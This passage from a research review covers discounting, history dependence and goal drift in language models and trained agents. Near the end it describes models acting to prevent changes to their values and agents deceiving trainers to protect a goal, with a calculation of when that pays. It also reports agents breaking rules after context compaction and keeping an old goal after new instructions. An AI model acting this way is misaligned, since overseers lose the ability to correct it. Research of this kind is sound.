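An agent may give the same answer after two histories even if they have left it in different states. Haskell treats two histories as equivalent only if the environment is in the same state, the agent is indifferent between the histories whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any identical further step. Suppose a craving sets in only after two uses of A in a row. An agent that has never used A and one that has just used it once may value A equally now, but after one more use only the second will have the craving. The tester can look for such differences by giving both agents the same further step and testing them again.

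### Repeating the test later

In the cells where both options are further off, the agent's choices are only plans. To find out whether the agent keeps to them, the tester lets one period pass and offers the choice again. Starting with a fresh history, D first chooses B but then switches to A. H still chooses B if it has not used A in the meantime. If H has used A repeatedly, it also switches, so the tester has to control what happens between the two choices.

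The tester should also repeat the choice between A now and B one period later after a longer interval in which the agents use neither item. If fresh agents answer differently, something other than past use of A has changed, such as a discount factor that depends on the date. If only the habituated agents move back towards their original answers, the habit is fading. Li and colleagues disturbed the memories of trained policies and found that they soon returned to their earlier pattern, so an effect measured immediately after a history may be short-lived.

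For a language model, no time passes between turns except what the text or the software indicates. The tester can represent a delay by stating a later date or adding unrelated turns, and should try the two separately because their effects may differ. If an agent continues training between tests, the fresh and habituated copies need the same further training. Otherwise the tester cannot separate the effect of the first history from the effect of the later training.

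## What has been measured in language models and trained agents

Some researchers have measured how language models treat delay, and others have measured how a model's past affects its choices. None of the studies in this section varies delay and history independently, as the two-by-two test requires. Researchers ask most questions about delay at the start of a new conversation, when the model has almost no history. The answers may reveal something about discounting, but they can't show whether a model's own choices change what it prefers.

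### Discount rates from a questionnaire

Psychologists often measure discounting with the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. One item offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and another offers $11 today or $30 in seven days. The score is the k that best fits the answers under hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) with t in days, so a higher k means less patience.

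In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to four models and compared the results with published figures for people.

| Respondent | k | Delay at which a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
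| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |

By this measure, the models' k is five to eight times lower than the control group's. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also retested the two Qwen models by varying the later amount in each item, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer changed. These switching points should have given a k close to 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B if that value described the model well, but the median was 0.018 and the mean 0.076, both higher than the human figure. The model therefore looks more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient in the retest.

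Some answers do not fit any plausible discount function. When Qwen3-4B reasoned step by step, it had a switching point on only 10 of the 27 items, and it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Qwen3-8B, told to answer as someone dependent on heroin, chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had the same amount immediately. Its reasoning mentioned impulse control. The persona describes a past the model never had, so it does not provide the history that the two-by-two test requires.

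### Fitting a curve to several delays

Other studies fit a curve to choices at several delays. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and various amounts between one and 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later amount had to be to be valued equally, and took the reciprocal as the discount weight. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's weights. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. The main analysis excluded models whose answers did not give a consistent curve.

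Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the discount curve alone does not support this conclusion. For example, an exponential agent with a monthly discount factor of 0.98 gives a reward 60 months away a weight of 0.30, while a hyperbolic agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t is in months, gives it 0.08. The models' weights could also reflect uncertainty about whether later payments would arrive.

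*EconEvals* (2025) describes a similar test in which the model chooses between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers fit an annual interest rate to each model's choices and calculate how reliably the model follows it. In another version, the prompt specifies the interest rate. A model that fails this version may be bad at the calculation, in which case its other choices are weak evidence of its patience. In both versions, the model chooses on behalf of a user, so the result may describe the advice it gives rather than what it would choose for itself.

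All of these questions offer an immediate reward. A curve fitted to the answers predicts how a model will choose when both rewards are delayed, but the questions do not test that prediction. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used two delayed payments. Option A paid 20 cents in one week in the first of eight questions, and the amount fell by one cent with each later question. Option B always paid 20 cents in four weeks. Each of twelve models reported only the number of the question at which it would first switch to B.

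For this list, the hyperbolic formula predicts that a respondent with k = 0.0025 values 20 cents in four weeks as much as 19 cents in one week, and that a respondent with k = 0.013 values it as much as 16 cents in one week. Asking the same model both types of question, with the same amounts and wording, would show whether its k carries over from immediate to delayed rewards.

Mazyaki and colleagues mainly tested whether instructions change models' answers. They told models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the implied discount factors. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Some models, including Grok-3, gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied widely. A large difference shows that a model can follow an instruction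 about time, but not how it discounts without one.

### Answers that follow the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models 960 investment prompts each. Every prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also stated a deadline. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. These prompts test whether a model takes the deadline into account, not how patient it is, because a reward that arrives too late is worth nothing under any discount function.

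The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the $20,000 in 95 to 100 per cent of these cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would come too late. It was mostly choosing whichever option was presented first. With a two-year deadline, swapping the order changed its answer every time.

A high score does not prove that a model reasoned about delivery dates. Claude Opus 4.7 always took the smaller sum when the deadline was under ten years and the larger sum when it was ten years. The larger sum always arrived in ten years, so a fixed ten-year cut-off would produce the same answers. Changing the delivery date to seven years would distinguish the two explanations.

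The prompts without a deadline are closer to a test of discounting. The table shows how often five models chose the larger, later sum.

| Model | Smaller sum listed first | Larger sum listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever option was presented second, so its choosing the larger sum 62 per cent of the time overall does not show moderate patience. GPT-5.4 responded more to the amounts, choosing the larger sum 62.5 per cent of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000. An exponential discounter with a rate of about 18 per cent a year would be indifferent between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years.

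The effect of an option's position can be mistaken for discounting or history dependence. Suppose the sooner reward always comes first, and the model favours the first option equally in every cell of the two-by-two test. In the equation from the last section, this would raise only a, which measures impatience. But the position effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 depended strongly on the deadline. If it also varied with the delay or the history, it could change b, c or d. A tester therefore has to present the options in both orders within every cell.

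*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports each model's fitted probability of choosing the later reward across a grid of amounts and delays. This probability should rise with the premium for waiting and fall with the delay. For most of the models, including several that reason before answering, it did not follow this pattern. One could still fit a discount rate to such answers, but it would not predict the model's choices.

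### Changing time preference from inside the model

Steering can change a model's choices without changing the conversation it is given. It adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with a vector associated with long-term rather than short-term answers. At the most effective setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. At a slightly higher strength, the model's text got worse. They call the evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model.

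Because the history was the same with and without the vector, past choices cannot explain the change. But the vector may have made the model favour text about the long term without changing its discount function. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a user asks whether to take one sum now or another later. The steering vector comes from questions that do not involve these choices. The researchers state delays in days where possible, because "a year" may have different associations from "365 days".

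Such a test could show which part of the discount function has changed. A lower k would reduce the later amount the model requires, by a larger proportion at longer delays. A general preference for the later option would reduce it by the same proportion at every delay, as would a weaker present bias (a higher β) in a quasi-hyperbolic agent. Delaying both rewards would separate these two, because β would then apply to both rewards and cancel, while a general preference for the later option would remain.

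### Asking the same questions twice

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) is the study closest to the two-by-two test. Ozer and Nti gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered it 30 times in each condition. In one condition, a new conversation began with a sentence telling the model that it was under pressure. In another, the model answered the questionnaire normally, then received the same sentence and answered again. Half the time, the researchers multiplied all the amounts by 1.3 to guard against memorized answers. They also varied the order of the items and the position of the immediate reward.

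All seven models were patient at first, with median k between 0.0003 and 0.006. The pressure sentence raised k 2.8-fold in a new conversation, and four of the models accounted for most of the increase. When the sentence came after the models had answered once, it raised k 12.6-fold. In 87 per cent of these conversations, the second set of answers moved towards immediate rewards, and in 1.4 per cent it moved the other way.

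This is a large effect of the earlier exchange on choices about delay, but the cause is unclear because there was no condition in which models simply answered the questionnaire again, without the pressure sentence. Two explanations fit the figures:

- Repeating the questionnaire could raise k about 4.5-fold on its own. Combined with a 2.8-fold effect of pressure, this gives 12.6.
- Repetition could have no effect on its own, but make the pressure sentence more powerful.

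Neither explanation requires a change in preferences. Ozer and Nti think a model takes a repeated question as a request to answer differently. The wording may encourage this, since the sentence in their pilot included the phrase "your honest responses for the same questions", which could suggest that the first answers were not honest. The effect would then come from what the model infers about the user.

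In another condition, Ozer and Nti told models, without mentioning pressure, that they had failed several times, been criticized for each failure and were frustrated. This raised k 1.4-fold. After the researchers removed sets of answers in which the model had chosen the same letter for every item, the increase was only 1.1-fold and no longer statistically significant.

### Earlier investments and abandoned searches

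Sunk-cost experiments test whether an agent continues a course of action because of what it has already spent on it. They vary the agent's history but usually not the delay. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model first chose which of two company divisions should receive $10 million. Five years later in the story, it divided another $20 million between them. In a second version, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that went to the division funded first.

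| Who made the first investment | After poor results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

Most of the variation comes from the results, which are evidence about the division's prospects. The comparison between rows is more relevant to history dependence because the results are the same. After poor results, the model gave the division slightly less when it had chosen that division itself than when the predecessor had, which is the opposite of what attachment to its own choice would predict. However, the model was also told that its job depended on its judgment in the version where it had made the first investment, but not in the other, so the versions differed in more than who made that investment.

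Other versions produced much more escalation. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one only advised the other. In another scenario, the model played a finance executive who had backed a failing division for over two decades. On average, it gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million investment. But the executive also held stock options tied to that division, and so had a reason to support it even if the past had no influence.

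Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In comparable experiments, a past investment makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. The experiment described the investment to the model instead of having the model make it, so the result does not rule out a sunk-cost effect from the model's own choices.

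Bose also shows why famous experiments can be misleading when the subject is a language model. In a well-known conformity test, gpt-oss-120B followed an obviously wrong majority 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never otherwise. A model may similarly recognize a standard discounting or sunk-cost task and give the answers people are known to give.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests longer histories in agents that search for information. It compares inserted histories of unsuccessful searches with histories of neutral documents that have the same number of turns and about the same length. The switching rate was 63.5 percentage points lower after the unsuccessful searches. Learning is an unlikely explanation, because those searches should have taught the agent that its strategy was failing. The agent may have been committed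 to the strategy, or it may have continued the pattern in the text.

In the same study, a Qwen model switched 8 points less often when the inserted work was described as someone else's. An agent attached to its own past choices would be expected to switch more often in that case. The researchers also rigged early search results so that agents would produce their own unsuccessful histories. Many runs ended before the agent reached an ordinary search, but in the runs that reached one, agents generally switched at high rates. The effect of an inserted history may therefore not carry over to a history that the agent produced itself.

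*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a measure similar to the indifference amount R. In one task, a participant can keep pursuing a goal or give it up for a better one. The measure is the calculated gain from switching at which the participant is equally likely to switch or persist. For an ideal agent, it is zero. People tend to persist too long, while Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, gave up its goals too readily. Either bias could come from an effect of past effort or from poor planning.

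A model's earlier answer can affect a later one even when the question is about a fact rather than a preference. In the experiment on the latitudes of cities, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model became more confident in its first answer, and less likely to change it, when that answer was visible. They considered whether the model had merely copied the answer without attending to the question, and they report evidence against the idea that text in the conversation simply overrides what the model learned in training.

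### Waiting twenty times for a second marshmallow

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight models, mostly small or older ones, a repeated choice about delay. At each of 20 steps, a model could eat one marshmallow and end the task, or wait. If it waited until the end, it received two. The models ate the marshmallow early in about one in six of the 84,540 runs.

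A fixed discount function predicts that waiting in this task becomes more attractive as the end approaches. An agent with δ = 0.95 per step values two marshmallows in 20 steps at 2 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.72, so it takes one immediately. With 13 steps left, the two are worth 2 × 0.95¹³ = 1.03, so an agent at that point would wait. An agent that starts to wait should therefore continue, and if its choices include some constant random error, its risk of giving up should fall with every step.

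The combined results broadly fit this prediction. At the first step, 6.2 per cent of agents ate the marshmallow, and the risk was low afterwards. But for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral-Small-2505, the risk rose again late in the task, which a fixed discount function does not explain. A preference against waiting that strengthens with the time already waited could explain it, but so could a tendency to write stories in which someone finally gives in. Late in the task, models more often gave fatigue as their reason. Bogdanov and colleagues think this shift in language most likely comes from how people write about self-control.

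The design cannot separate delay from history, because every step adds one past decision to wait and removes one step of delay. In the formal description of the task, the model observes only the step number and, in some conditions, what other agents have done. To separate the two, a researcher could compare a model halfway through the 20-step task with one starting a new 10-step task. Both would be ten steps from the reward, but only the first would already have waited ten times.

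### Discount factors used in training

A researcher could compare the discount factor used to train a reinforcement-learning agent with one fitted to the agent's behaviour. None of the studies above does this. The comparison should be easier than inferring a person's discount factor, because the designer knows the agent's reward function and can change the size and timing of rewards.

Suppose a designer trains an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and then offers it 10 units of reward now or more in three steps. The agent should be indifferent when the later reward is 10/0.95³, or 11.66. If it is instead indifferent at 12.02, the fitted factor is about 0.94. The agent may still have learned its objective. If each training episode had a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step, each step of delay would have multiplied a reward's expected value by 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The agent may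 be applying the same discount in a test where episodes never end early.

The comparison makes less sense for a language model. Any discount factor in its reinforcement learning applies to steps of training, such as tokens or turns, and has no direct connection to how the model treats the words "in a month" in a prompt.

### Which cells the studies fill

In the table, "fresh" means the model has made no relevant earlier choices. "Immediate" means the sooner reward is available at once, and "delayed" means both rewards arrive later.

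| Study | Past choices | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | None | Fresh, immediate |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, investments | None | Fresh, delayed |
| *Utility Engineering* | None | Fresh, immediate |
| *EconEvals* | None | Fresh, immediate |
| *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* | None | Fresh, immediate |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | None | Fresh, delayed |
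| *Sparks of Rationality* | None | Fresh only, with a range of delays |
| Ozer and Nti | The model's own answers to the same items | Fresh, immediate; and immediate after earlier answers, but only with the pressure sentence |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Earlier decisions to wait | No separate cells, because history and delay change together |
| Barkett and colleagues | Own or inherited investment | None, because delay does not vary |
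| Bose | Described investment | None, because delay does not vary |
| *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* | Inserted or self-produced searches | None, because delay does not vary |
| *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* | Earlier pursuit of a goal | None, because delay does not vary |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Own earlier answer, shown or hidden | None, because the questions are factual |

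Results from different rows cannot be combined into a full test, because the models, amounts and wording differ. Extending Ozer and Nti's experiment would be simpler. Researchers could ask the same questions again without the pressure sentence, then run both rounds with 30 days added to every date. The choice between $11 today and $30 in a week would become $11 in 30 days or $30 in 37 days. They would also have to give some copies of the models a history of impatient answers, because nearly all the models' own first answers were patient. The models would still receive no money, so the experiment could show an effect of past answers but not of past rewards.

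## What the distinction implies for the stability of learned goals

When a learned agent departs from an earlier choice or plan, whether its goal has changed depends on what "goal" means. The term could refer to the agent's choices, its ranking of the options at a given moment, or its choice rule, which is the whole mapping from options, delays and history to choice. Each of these can change while another stays the same.

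### Choices, rankings and choice rules

The table shows how four events affect exponential agents with δ = 0.95. Before the event, each agent prefers 110 grams of chocolate tomorrow to 100 grams today.

| Event | Choice | Ranking of the two rewards | Choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop announces that it will be closed tomorrow | changes | same | same |
| An agent prone to the craving eats chocolate | changes | changes | same |
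| Training lowers δ to 0.85 | changes | changes | changes |
| Training lowers δ to 0.92 | same | same | changes |

Here, a stable goal means that the choice rule stays the same. The agent with the craving therefore has a stable goal, even though what it wants varies from day to day. The agent in the last row does not have a stable goal, because its choice rule has changed. It still waits for 110 grams tomorrow, because they are worth 101.2 today, so an observer would notice the change only if the later reward were smaller. For example, the agent would no longer wait for 108 grams, whose value today has fallen from 102.6 to 99.4.

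### Diagnosing a reversal

Suppose an agent plans on day 0 to take 14 units of item B on day 11 rather than 10 units of item A on day 10. It then uses A every day, and on day 10 it takes the 10 units of A instead.

Agents D and H from the two-by-two test could both do this, D because of its present bias and H because of a lasting habit it did not foresee on day 0. Here H forms the habit for whichever item it uses repeatedly, and that item becomes worth 1.4 times as much to it. A third agent, T, has neither present bias nor a habit, but further training between the two dates lowered its discount factor from 0.95 to 0.7, so on day 10 it values B at 9.8 and takes A. Of the three agents, only T has changed the rule it follows.

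The reversal looks the same in all three cases, but the agents behave differently in further tests. In the table, "memory" means everything that carries the agent's history except its weights.

| Test after the reversal | D: fixed present bias | H: fixed habit | T: changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the memory, then offer 10 A now or 14 B next period | A | B | A |
| Clear the memory and reload the weights from day 0, then make the same offer | A | B | B |
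| Clear the memory, have the agent use B for ten periods, then offer 10 A now or 8 B next period | A | B | A |
| Keep the memory, and on day 20 ask for a plan for 10 A on day 30 or 14 B on day 31 | plans B | plans A | plans A |
| Let the agent choose on day 30 | A | A | A |

The first two tests are enough to tell these three agents apart. If clearing the memory restores the original choice, the history caused the change. If the tester also has to reload the old weights, training changed the rule. If neither step restores it, the agent would have taken A on day 0 if A had been available immediately.

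The other tests check whether the diagnosis predicts new choices. Once H has used B repeatedly, it should give up 10 units of A for only 8 of B. D should repeat its mistake on day 30, because on day 20 both rewards are far off again and it makes the same plan. T should make a new plan and keep it. An agent can combine these causes, and the tester then needs the full set of delays and histories from the two-by-two test.

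### Steady choices from changing tastes

The reverse mistake is to infer a stable goal from choices that never seem to change. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, describe consumers whose tastes change but who buy exactly what someone with fixed tastes would buy.

A consumer divides a budget among three periods. She chooses her first-period consumption c₁ using the utility function U₁(c₁, c₂, c₃). In the second period she divides what is left using U₂(c₂, c₃), which may also depend on c₁. Her tastes have changed if, for some c₁, the two functions rank later consumption differently. A naive consumer ignores the coming change when she chooses c₁, and a sophisticated one allows for it. Selden and Wei call the consumption plan effectively consistent if the naive and sophisticated consumers would buy the same amounts at all prices and incomes, and if maximizing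 a single unchanging utility function Û would lead to those purchases.

They give two sufficient conditions. Under the first, the utilities have the form

U₁ = f₁(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) and U₂ = f₂(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃).

The function f can change between the periods, but g must stay the same. If the budget is y and the price of first-period consumption is p₁, the consumer's best c₁ satisfies

p₁c₁ + p₁g(c₁)/g′(c₁) = y.

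Neither version of f appears in this equation, so the change in her tastes cannot affect what she buys first. Afterwards, f₂ alone determines how she divides the rest. Someone who had used f₂ from the start would have bought the same amounts.

Under the second condition, U₁ = f(c₁) + g₁(c₂) + c₃ and U₂ = g₂(c₂) + c₃. Each extra unit of consumption in the third period adds the same utility, so the consumer sets c₁ by comparing the first period with the third. The change from g₁ to g₂ does not affect this comparison.

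Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with logarithmic utility meets the first condition. With β = 0.8, δ = 0.95, equal prices and a budget of 100, the consumer first maximizes ln c₁ + 0.76 ln c₂ + 0.722 ln c₃. In the second period she maximizes ln c₂ + 0.76 ln c₃.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her plan in period 1, if naive | 40.3 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| What she buys | 40.3 | 33.9 | 25.8 |
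| Weights in Û | 1 | 0.842 | 0.640 |

The naive consumer abandons her plan in the second period. A consumer with the weights in the last row would have planned from the start to buy 33.9 and 25.8, and would have done so. The two make identical purchases at all prices, so purchases alone cannot distinguish them. The weights in Û are tied to calendar dates. The second period's weight is 0.842 times the first's, and the third's is 0.76 times the second's, so the second consumer is time consistent but not time invariant.

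Selden and Wei say their test of purchase data cannot in general distinguish these consumers, but that bond data can distinguish an inconsistent naive consumer from a consistent one. If a consumer must buy bonds in period 1 that pay out in periods 2 and 3, her purchases reveal her plan. The naive consumer would buy bonds worth 30.6 for period 2 and 29.1 for period 3, then sell some of the period 3 bonds.

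Selden and Wei show that no Û exists if they replace the logarithm with the other functions that have a constant elasticity of substitution. But the logarithmic example still shows that steady choices do not prove a stable goal. A developer who sees a learned agent make the same choices for months also has to ask whether a changed rule would have produced different choices in the recorded situations.

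### Rules that can fit anything

The definition of stability used here faces a serious objection. If a choice rule can depend on the entire history, some fixed rule will fit anything an agent does, so no reversal could ever count as a change of goal. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B in each of ten periods. Counting every possible sequence of earlier choices, there are 1,023 points at which it might have to choose, and a single run passes through ten of them. A rule that lists the ten observed choices and leaves the other 1,013 blank would fit that run.

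The objection can also extend to T. Training lowered T's discount factor, but if "history" includes the training data, T also followed a fixed rule, made up of its initial weights and the training algorithm.

The tester has to state the rule before seeing the choices it is meant to explain, and the rule has to predict choices in new situations. H's rule, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a habit multiplier of 1.4, predicts that H will take 8 units of B after using B for ten periods, and that prediction could be false. A list of ten past choices predicts nothing about this offer. A flexible rule should also fit real choices better than random ones, but Crawford's one-quarter habit model did not.

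The tester also has to say in advance what counts as history. For an agent with fixed weights, it makes sense to count its memory as history and its weights as part of the rule, because the tester can reset one without the other. For an agent that keeps learning while in use, a developer may care more about whether the learning process is stable. The rule then has to predict how new training data will change the agent's choices, which is much harder.

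Even a successful rule has been tested only on some histories. An agent might follow it for a hundred steps and depart from it at the thousandth, so the tests are evidence of stability only for histories like those tested.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from a goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. They used the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, to give the agent a goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing emissions. They then used emails and news articles to pressure it towards the other aim. The main drift score is the fall in the share of the budget spent on stocks suited to its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

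The experiment tested four models, with 20 random seeds per setting. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift was significantly lower when the prompt also included an instruction to ignore the competing goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits as a means to an end, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never received a drift score above zero in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks.

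To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that only repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions explains little of it. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They propose that agents continue the patterns in their past turns, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

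These experiments rule out agent T's explanation, since the weights stayed fixed during each run. They cannot test agent D's explanation, because the tested agent never chose between a smaller benefit sooner and a larger one later. They do vary the history, but the history also carries information. An agent that reads repeated complaints from investors may conclude that its employer now wants something else, without any change in how it ranks outcomes.

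In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) assigned histories more directly. Most of the models they tested came out in 2025, and these newer models barely drifted over 30 steps in the original trading test. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

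Each model had the same weights and instructions with both histories, so the history must have made the difference. But it need not have changed the model's preferences, because it changed the model's starting position as well as the text it read. The models inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio, and the score counts everything they hold. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from an agent that had drifted under pressure.

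In another of their experiments, a model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. Their choices were stable, but they no longer followed the goal in their instructions. A drift test that kept the original goal throughout would have given these runs a good score.

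An agent's trained values can also affect whether it drifts. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents twelve requests in random order and an instruction that favoured one value over another. They varied which value the instruction favoured and whether comments in the code argued against it, with ten runs for each of the four combinations. When the instruction put efficiency ahead of security and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from never violating the instruction to violating it in every run by the ninth step. It hardly drifted when the instruction favoured security.

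Because the requests came in random order, harder requests at the end cannot explain the rise. But comments and past violations built up together, so either could have caused it. Clearing the conversation at the ninth step while leaving the comments in the code would separate their effects. This study didn't vary delays either.

### What returns after a reset

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, came closer to a reset test. When a conversation becomes too long, the software around a model often replaces the older turns with a summary, a step called compaction. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it with the full history in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of cases. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the text.

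The restored text shows that a fixed way of responding to instructions produced both results, though an observer who saw only the actions might think the agent had stopped caring about the rule. Length does not explain the change, at least for GLM-5.1, which never broke the rule in a long conversation that Chen left uncompressed. The change is also not a history-dependent preference in the strict sense, because agents with the rule in their context had different information from agents without it.

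Chen's results also suggest a difference between goals given in text and goals acquired in training. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models often follow without being told. Arike and colleagues also caution that they studied only goals from prompts. A trained goal may be more stable when the model reads new text, but these experiments give little evidence about how it would respond to further training.

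Resetting part of an agent can leave some of its history in place. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive and let it store memories, which raised its decisiveness score from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring the original description but keeping the memories lowered the score only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained. This was a small single-author experiment in which one model answered five tasks and another scored the answers, but the result fits a history-dependent rule in which the memories carry the effect.

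Tallam followed it with a pilot on two models and set the criterion for success beforehand. After the partial reset, the responses' distance from the original responses had to be at least 30 per cent of what it was before the reset, allowing for sampling error. On a measure of difference in meaning, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, so the pilot passed. But Tallam points out that any change in the context might alter a model's wording this much, and the pilot had no condition that also cleared the memory. The "memories" were a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that the agent had not written. An agent with the same notes that had never had the decisive description would have received the same input as the reset agent. The pilot therefore met the first requirement for a good test, a prediction fixed in advance, but could not separate the possible causes.

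### Binding a later self

An agent that foresees its own reversals may have a reason to prevent them. The hyperbolic gym-goer in Skalse and Abate's example values its plan to exercise at 1 unit more than going home at the start, but at 1 unit less once it has the membership. If it foresees this change, it should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit at the start for a device that makes it exercise. A penalty of 2 units for going home would work, and the agent would lose nothing as long as it exercised.

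The agent could also change how its later self discounts. If that self gave the benefits of exercise a relative weight of 2/3, as the agent did at the start, instead of 1/2, exercise would be worth 4 at the gym and the plan would need no penalty. Strotz's result implies that an agent with any non-exponential discount function will, for some rewards, have a reason to make this kind of change.

This argument has several limits. The later self has the opposite incentive, and would give up as much as 1 unit to escape the device. If escape is easy, an aware agent will expect to escape and won't adopt the device. A naive agent won't see a need for the device, and an agent that foresees its own habit doesn't need it.

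The benefit can also be small. In the example from Selden and Wei, the quasi-hyperbolic consumer would gain from binding herself to spend 30.6 and 29.1 in the last two periods. Valued from the first period, the gain is equivalent to only about 0.4 per cent of her budget, which is too little for an agent to accept a change to itself that is risky or uses substantial resources.

It is also unclear why the earlier self should decide, the concern behind Pitis's compromise of partly resetting the weights.

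### Protecting a goal

A second argument applies even to agents with no time inconsistency. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that goal-directed systems would tend to develop certain subgoals whatever their main goal was. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody needs to program these subgoals in, because they follow from the rational pursuit of almost any goal. One is to preserve the main goal. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions pursue the same one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists goal preservation among the commonly proposed subgoals.

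Critics accept this only in part. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow argues that desires picked at random make certain choices more likely but don't guarantee them. Gallow still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a different objection to the related argument about self-preservation, which is that something that serves one of an agent's goals need not serve all its goals taken together. The same objection applies to goal preservation, since an agent that also wants to accept its developers' corrections may do better by letting them change one of its other goals.

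There is some evidence from language models. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which models sometimes acted to prevent changes to their values even though no prompt had told them to.

Discounting affects how strong an agent's incentive is to protect its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that behaves as its trainers want so that training will not modify its goal and it can pursue that goal afterwards. The agent has a reason to do this if it plans over a long horizon. Suppose that an agent must give up 10 units today to protect its goal and gains 20 units ten periods later. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95 per period, the gain is worth 11.97 units today, so the agent protects its goal. With δ = 0.9, the gain is worth only 6.97 units, so the agent does not.

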